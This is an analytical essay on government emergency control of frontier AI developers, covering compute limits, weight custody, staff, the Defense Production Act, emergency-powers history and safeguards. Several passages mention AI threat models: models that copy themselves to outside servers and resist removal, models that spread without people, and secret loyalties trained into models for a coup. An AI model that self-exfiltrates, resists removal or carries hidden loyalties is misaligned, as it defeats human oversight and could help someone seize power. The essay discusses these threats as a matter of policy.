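The imminence condition assumes that a government can still act effectively once a danger is close. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this may be false for AI, because officials may have lost the ability to restrain it by the time they are convinced they must.

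He argues that it is much easier to stop people from creating a dangerous model than to stop them from using it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a small cluster. Barnett describes an international system that would keep dangerous models from being created by banning training runs above a set amount of computing, gathering large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restricting research that would make the limit useless.

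He then lists 15 developments that could defeat such a system and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and countries' refusal to admit inspectors. He considers six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. The remaining five are almost impossible to undo:

- continued progress in algorithms
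- new methods that need far less computing for training
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can survive and spread without people

Delay matters because better algorithms weaken legal limits on computing. Estimates vary widely, but the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train today and the legal limit is 10^26. A developer could build that model without breaking the limit in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers.

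Creating a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, even if its developer regrets it. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Barnett points out that nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. He also thinks officials may not recognise when it becomes too late, so he advises them to act early.

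The objection is that this reasoning removes the limit set by requiring the danger to be imminent. A government could claim in any year, about almost any technology, that it might lose the chance to act later. Barnett's point about missing warning signs makes the problem worse, since a lack of evidence that the danger is near no longer counts against acting. Governments that declared unwarranted emergencies in the past also said that waiting would be too dangerous. The introductory note to the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles* describes such declarations as one of the main instruments governments have used to deny people's rights, very often on the pretext of a threat to the nation.

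Courts have read imminence less strictly than the objection suggests. The European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to wait for disaster, and judges the danger mainly on the facts known at the time. It accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before any comparable attack in Britain. But it still applied the other conditions, and ruled against Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial because British suspects did not face the same treatment.

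In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice went a little further and accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's fears too uncertain. Barnett's argument would have the same problem, because he claims only that governments may lose control and that the dangerous models may arrive.

His actual recommendations remove much of the dispute. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require reports from developers and talk to rival governments. He says these steps do not amount to a halt. Legislatures can adopt nearly all of them as ordinary law, which does not require an imminent danger.

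Barnett's measures could also do harm. Chips that work only while they report their location would give the authorities a new form of surveillance, and limiting direct sales to small buyers would favour the large cloud companies. A system that monitors what every large data centre is doing could also help a government take compute for itself. These objections are fair even from people who share his fears, and they are reasons to debate the measures in a legislature, where opponents can propose amendments.

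The cost test suggests why preparation can be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI later threatens a $10 trillion loss. Without preparation, an emergency order would remove a tenth of that risk, because officials would not know where the chips were. With preparation, it would remove half. The improvement is worth 0.05 × $10 trillion × 0.4 = $200 billion, far more than the cost of a $5 billion tracking system. The system would still be worth its cost if the chance were only 0.2 per cent. The case for preparation depends less on this probability than the case for a pause did, because preparation is much cheaper.

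In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. These would include ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and emergency plans for labour-market shocks, international instability and loss of control over AI. The 22 authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, also warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

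They favor preparing because AI could advance faster than Congress can legislate. One estimate they cite implies that if AI systems fully take over AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary, and a shortage of computing for experiments could prevent the speedup. But if the estimate is even roughly right, it would be too late for Congress to start drafting a law once the signs became clear. The 2008 bank rescue took two weeks, even though legislators already understood banks. Mark and Scher make a similar point about waiting for a disaster before regulating. The United States created its aviation regulator only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but a country can recover from a plane crash and might not recover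 from an AI disaster.

A law passed in advance could partly satisfy both sides of the dispute. It could set up monitoring immediately but allow a halt only after specified evidence appeared, such as a test showing that a model can copy itself to outside servers and resist removal. The government would then have the power in advance but could use it only when the danger was imminent. Barnett might reply that the chosen evidence could appear too late, and nobody can rule that out. Legislators could reduce the risk by allowing short pauses on earlier warning signs and requiring much stronger evidence for long ones, since a mistaken pause does far less harm if it lasts a week than if it lasts a year.

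## Would emergency control work, and would it end?

An order can be lawful, popular and well justified and still fail because officials cannot carry it out. How hard it is to carry out depends on its aim. Halting training requires officials to prevent chips from being used for that one purpose, while taking over a developer and continuing its research requires hundreds of specialists to keep working hard for an owner they did not choose.

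### What a government would have to secure

| | To halt training | To take over and keep research going |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Control of power and networks at each large site | Working sites, with the technicians who maintain them |
| Model weights | Every copy, if the model itself is dangerous | One complete copy, with the code and data behind it |
| Staff | A few engineers who can confirm that the run has stopped | Most of the senior researchers, and their goodwill |
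| Operating knowledge | Very little | A great deal, much of it unwritten |
| Security | Guards against theft and secret training runs | The same, while hundreds of people keep their access |

Compute is the easiest of these to control, because cutting the power stops a training run. Reusing the chips is harder. jhallard estimates that another developer with the right staff could be using a seized data centre within weeks, while redirecting orders for new chips takes months or years. A developer under a halt order might also rent chips abroad, so the order would have to apply to its managers as well as its buildings.

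Weights are much harder to secure. Developers keep backups and often sell access through cloud companies, so copies sit in other firms' data centres. Officials could account for every copy in the companies' records and still miss one that an angry employee took home. If a developer has already published the weights, taking custody of its copies would not stop others from using the model.

Holding a secret model also becomes less useful quickly. jhallard expects that a system the government obtained today would trail the best closed models within three months, and might trail what capable hobbyists run at home within a year. If that is right, locking up a dangerous model would delay wider access to similar capabilities by about a year.

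Staff can leave, and the most valuable can leave most easily. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and according to jhallard a surprising share of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government would be harder to resist than that board, but it could not make those employees work either.

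jhallard works through an invented example in which the government forces a developer to remove a model's refusals. The developer delivers the new version, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, starting with those who work on making models behave as intended. Investors get nervous, the government lends money in return for board seats, and security clearances divide the remaining staff. In the end the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

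The example is an insider's informed guess, and it assumes the staff object to what the government wants. They might stay during a war that many of them supported. Most of the Manhattan Project's physicists joined voluntarily, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract. A government that wanted research would do better to copy that arrangement than to send soldiers.

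Even a cooperative team would be hard to supervise. Researchers make many decisions about a training run by judgement, and sometimes cannot explain why an experiment worked. jhallard notes that Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 had not regained a place among the top American developers. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year. Officials would therefore depend on the company's own engineers to tell them whether the company was obeying.

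A halt avoids most of these problems, because training stays stopped even if staff resign. But it uses up a country's lead faster. jhallard estimated the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026. If every American developer stopped training and Chinese developers carried on at the same pace, the lead would be gone in seven months. If a takeover of all the American developers halved their speed instead, the lead would still run out, but after 14 months.

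Developers are trying to automate as much of their research as they can, which may make government takeovers easier. As jhallard points out, a company run by 15 executives and many AI systems would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, unlike one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government might therefore wait for more automation before taking over. But researchers' ability to resign in protest is also a check on what the government does with the models, and automation would weaken that check.

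### Higgs's ratchet

Even if emergency control worked, the government might not fully give it up. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the United States from the depression of the 1890s onwards, that crises expand government power like a ratchet. The government takes on new powers quickly in a crisis and drops many of them afterwards, but it does not go back to where it would have been without the crisis. New agencies fight to survive, companies come to depend on their programmes, the public gets used to the new powers, and later presidents can cite the court rulings that approved them. Higgs cared less about how much the government spends than about which decisions it takes away from private people.

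Federal spending fits the theory only loosely. It rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell below 12 per cent by 1948. Most American price controls ended in 1946. Britain kept its wartime identity cards until 1952, soon after a court criticised officials for using a wartime law in peacetime.

Other wartime measures stayed in place. American employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. Some New York tenants live under rent controls that date from the same year. The 1920 law that returned the railways to their owners also gave federal regulators new power over rates.

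Property that a government has built or bought is especially likely to stay public. During the First World War, Woodrow Wilson began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make ingredients for explosives. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Henry Ford bid for the site in 1921, but Congress turned him down. The site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that still exists. A government that built data centres for a war would also have to decide whether to sell or keep them when the war ended.

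An emergency power can also end and later come back. The War Industries Board, which directed American factories in the First World War, closed within weeks of the armistice. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration modeled its industrial codes on the board and chose a former member to run them.

The theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe what the American government would look like without its wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars but still built a larger state than the United States did. Higgs treats the 1890s as an exception, a severe crisis in which President Cleveland's government refused to expand. His cases support a more modest claim, that some crisis powers last and that those with grateful beneficiaries are the most likely to last.

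### The Defense Production Act since 1950

The Defense Production Act (DPA) has followed that pattern. Its harshest powers, such as requisition, lapsed after the Korean War, while use of its power to hand out money declined and then grew. No president appears to have used that funding power between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee. The Pentagon reported four active projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Congress gave the fund that pays for them about $952 million in the ten years to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion in the next six years.

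Congress also widened the act's purposes to include energy and, in 2009, homeland security. Officials used the act to prioritize 515 orders after the 2017 hurricanes, buy 30,000 ventilators from General Motors in 2020, and address an infant formula shortage in 2022.

Trump used the Defense Production Act's funding power for oil in October 2026, less than two weeks before midterm elections in which high fuel prices were a risk to his party (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The administration planned to spend $150 million on fuel output. Experts told CBS News that this would do little to lower prices, partly because the United States already produces more fuel than it uses. Grabow (2026) calls the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*.

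Companies lobby to keep subsidies, which helps to explain why the funding power outlived the power to requisition. The same would probably happen with AI. Developers would want guaranteed military contracts to continue after the war, but would fight a training halt from the first day. Mobilising control is therefore more likely to become permanent than restraining control.

### National emergencies still in force

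In 1973 a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended them through the National Emergencies Act and made presidents renew later ones every year, as Little explains for History.com.

Presidents now routinely renew national emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), dated 24 June, includes 33 declarations made from November 1979 to 14 September 2001, and presidents were still renewing nine of them.

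| Subject of the emergency | Declared | Age in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government property | November 1979 | 46 years |
| Weapons of mass destruction | November 1994 | 31 years |
| Iranian oil development | March 1995 | 31 years |
| Drug traffickers | October 1995 | 30 years |
| Ships and Cuba | March 1996 | 30 years |
| Sudan | November 1997 | 28 years |
| Western Balkans | June 2001 | 24 years |
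| Export controls | August 2001 | 24 years |
| The attacks of 11 September | September 2001 | 24 years |

Officials have kept the export control emergency in force even though the gap in the law that prompted it has closed, because they still rely on it for some sanctions. In 2018 the government renewed one of the Iran emergencies two months late and carried on as if the renewal had been on time.

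Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, who cannot vote and seldom win in American courts. An emergency that stopped American companies from training models would have richer and louder opponents, so it would probably end sooner than the ages in the table suggest. Those ages still point to a weakness in the DPA Modernization Act. The Act would usually let the president give orders to industry only to address a declared emergency, but dozens are already in force and he can declare another at will.

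Presidents have also become less careful about what they call an emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and all five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Trump's 2019 border wall declaration did not follow a sudden crisis.

### Evidence from other countries

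About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether these provisions help. They built an index of how easily each constitution lets a government declare an emergency and how much extra power the government gets. They compared this index with deaths in natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

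More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more power, and the link was stronger where declaring an emergency was easy. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power instead of concentrating on the rescue. Another possibility is that badly governed countries tend both to write such constitutions and to handle disasters badly, which a statistical comparison cannot fully rule out.

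In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4 per cent, it would be 7 per cent in an emergency. Here too, the crisis itself may cause some of the erosion, and leaders who already plan to weaken democracy may be quicker to declare emergencies.

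Venezuela and Hungary show how governments abuse emergency powers. The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* describes how Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, declared an economic emergency in 2016, renewed it repeatedly and ruled by decree while the legislature lost its influence. In May 2022, when Hungary's pandemic emergency was about to end, the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine.

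None of this research concerns AI companies, but it suggests that broad powers and easily declared emergencies do little to protect people in a disaster. This weakens the common argument that a government needs as much freedom as possible when AI goes wrong.

### Should the state hold the most powerful AI?

Taking over AI could make it easier to seize power illegally, a danger that taking over railways did not pose. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers and officials to obey. In August 1991 the coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let someone seize power with fewer willing helpers.

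They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the systems best at hacking, strategy or weapons design for itself. A single government project would make each easier, because it would put the models under a leader who already commands the army and leave no independent developer with a comparable model that could help detect a hidden loyalty. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any such project to prepare for an attempted power grab from inside.

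Supporters of public control reply that power over AI is already concentrated among people nobody elected. Sanders said in December that AI gives a small number of companies far too much power, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the public cannot leave it to oligarchs.

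That is a good reason to limit the companies, but it does not follow that the state should have the models. A government already has all of the coercive power, including the police and courts, while a company has competitors. Voters can remove a government, but only as long as elections still work. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as centres of power, alongside the people, the state and companies, and proposes checks among all four. Moving control from five companies to one president would instead concentrate power further.

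Giving a government a veto over an AI company's decisions is safer than giving it possession of the company's models. Kim describes proposals for golden shares that would let a government block a company's decision when public safety is at risk. Officials could then stop a dangerous release without getting a model to use on their opponents. They could still abuse the veto to extract favours, but a court or legislature could undo that more easily than a coup.

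### Safeguards and their record

The DPA has had a sunset clause since it began, with mixed results. The clause makes Congress reconsider the act, which it has renewed at least 53 times, but it hasn't stopped the act from growing. It also hasn't guaranteed that the president has the act's powers in a war. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025. The first covered the whole of the Gulf War, and Congress later approved the act retroactively for that period.

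After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 permanent in 2006. Britain did better with the Coronavirus Act, which MPs reviewed every six months. Most of its remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. By then few people wanted to keep them, which is when a sunset clause works best.

A limit on each use of a power may do more to end emergency control than an end date for the whole law. As introduced, the DPA Modernization Act would stop a president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. The president could add up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under this limit, a president could ration AI chips during a blockade of Taiwan but could not quietly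 keep doing so for five years.

Legislative renewal works when an emergency ends unless legislators vote to extend it. Pennsylvania's governor declared an emergency over opioid addiction in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days. In May 2021 voters changed the state constitution so that such declarations end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the opioid emergency was over by the end of August. Under federal law, Congress has to act to end an emergency. It voted twice in 2019 to end the one over the border wall, but President Trump vetoed both resolutions. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, when President Biden was about to end it anyway. Renewal also gives little protection where the government controls the legislature, as it did in Hungary.

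Courts are better at deciding whether a power exists than whether officials need to use it. They stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months. But in 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to exclude Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision the Court has since disowned. Courts can also be too slow. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs about a year after the first ones took effect, and an AI developer that waited a year for a ruling would have fallen behind the frontier. A law on emergency control of AI should therefore require a first hearing within days and give judges technical advisers with security clearances.

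Compensation helps victims more than it restrains officials. Congress waited until 1988 to approve payments of $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. When the government loses a claim for taking property, the money usually comes from a central Treasury fund, so the agency that gave the order loses little from its own budget. Charging the agency instead would make officials more careful about seizing data centres, but it could also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

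Independent technical oversight has a useful precedent in the nuclear weapons industry. For decades the US government supervised safety at its own weapons plants, and several badly polluted their surroundings. In 1988 Congress created an outside board of experts to inspect the plants. The board cannot give orders, but the energy secretary has to respond publicly to its recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a stronger board for AI. The project would need the board's approval before training a new model or giving one wider permissions. She also proposes a separate team to estimate risks, and a channel through which engineers can object anonymously and get a decision.

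Such a board is only as independent as its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and left it without enough members to act. Fixed terms would not help much if the courts let presidents ignore them. An AI board would be harder to disable if Congress chose some of its members and the project lost its funding whenever the board could not meet.

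Canada offers the best example of a plan written before the crisis. In 1970 its government used a sweeping war powers law to jail hundreds of people without charge. Parliament replaced that law in 1988 with the Emergencies Act, which set time limits, required a parliamentary vote and made a public inquiry compulsory after every use. The government first used the act in February 2022, against truck drivers blocking central Ottawa, and ended the emergency after nine days. The inquiry found that the government had met the legal test for using it, but a federal judge disagreed in 2024.

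Canada's law kept a questionable emergency short and made ministers explain themselves under oath, though it did not prevent the emergency. An equivalent law for AI would also need technical preparation, such as tested ways to shut down each large data centre and a fast route for warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence reports to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.
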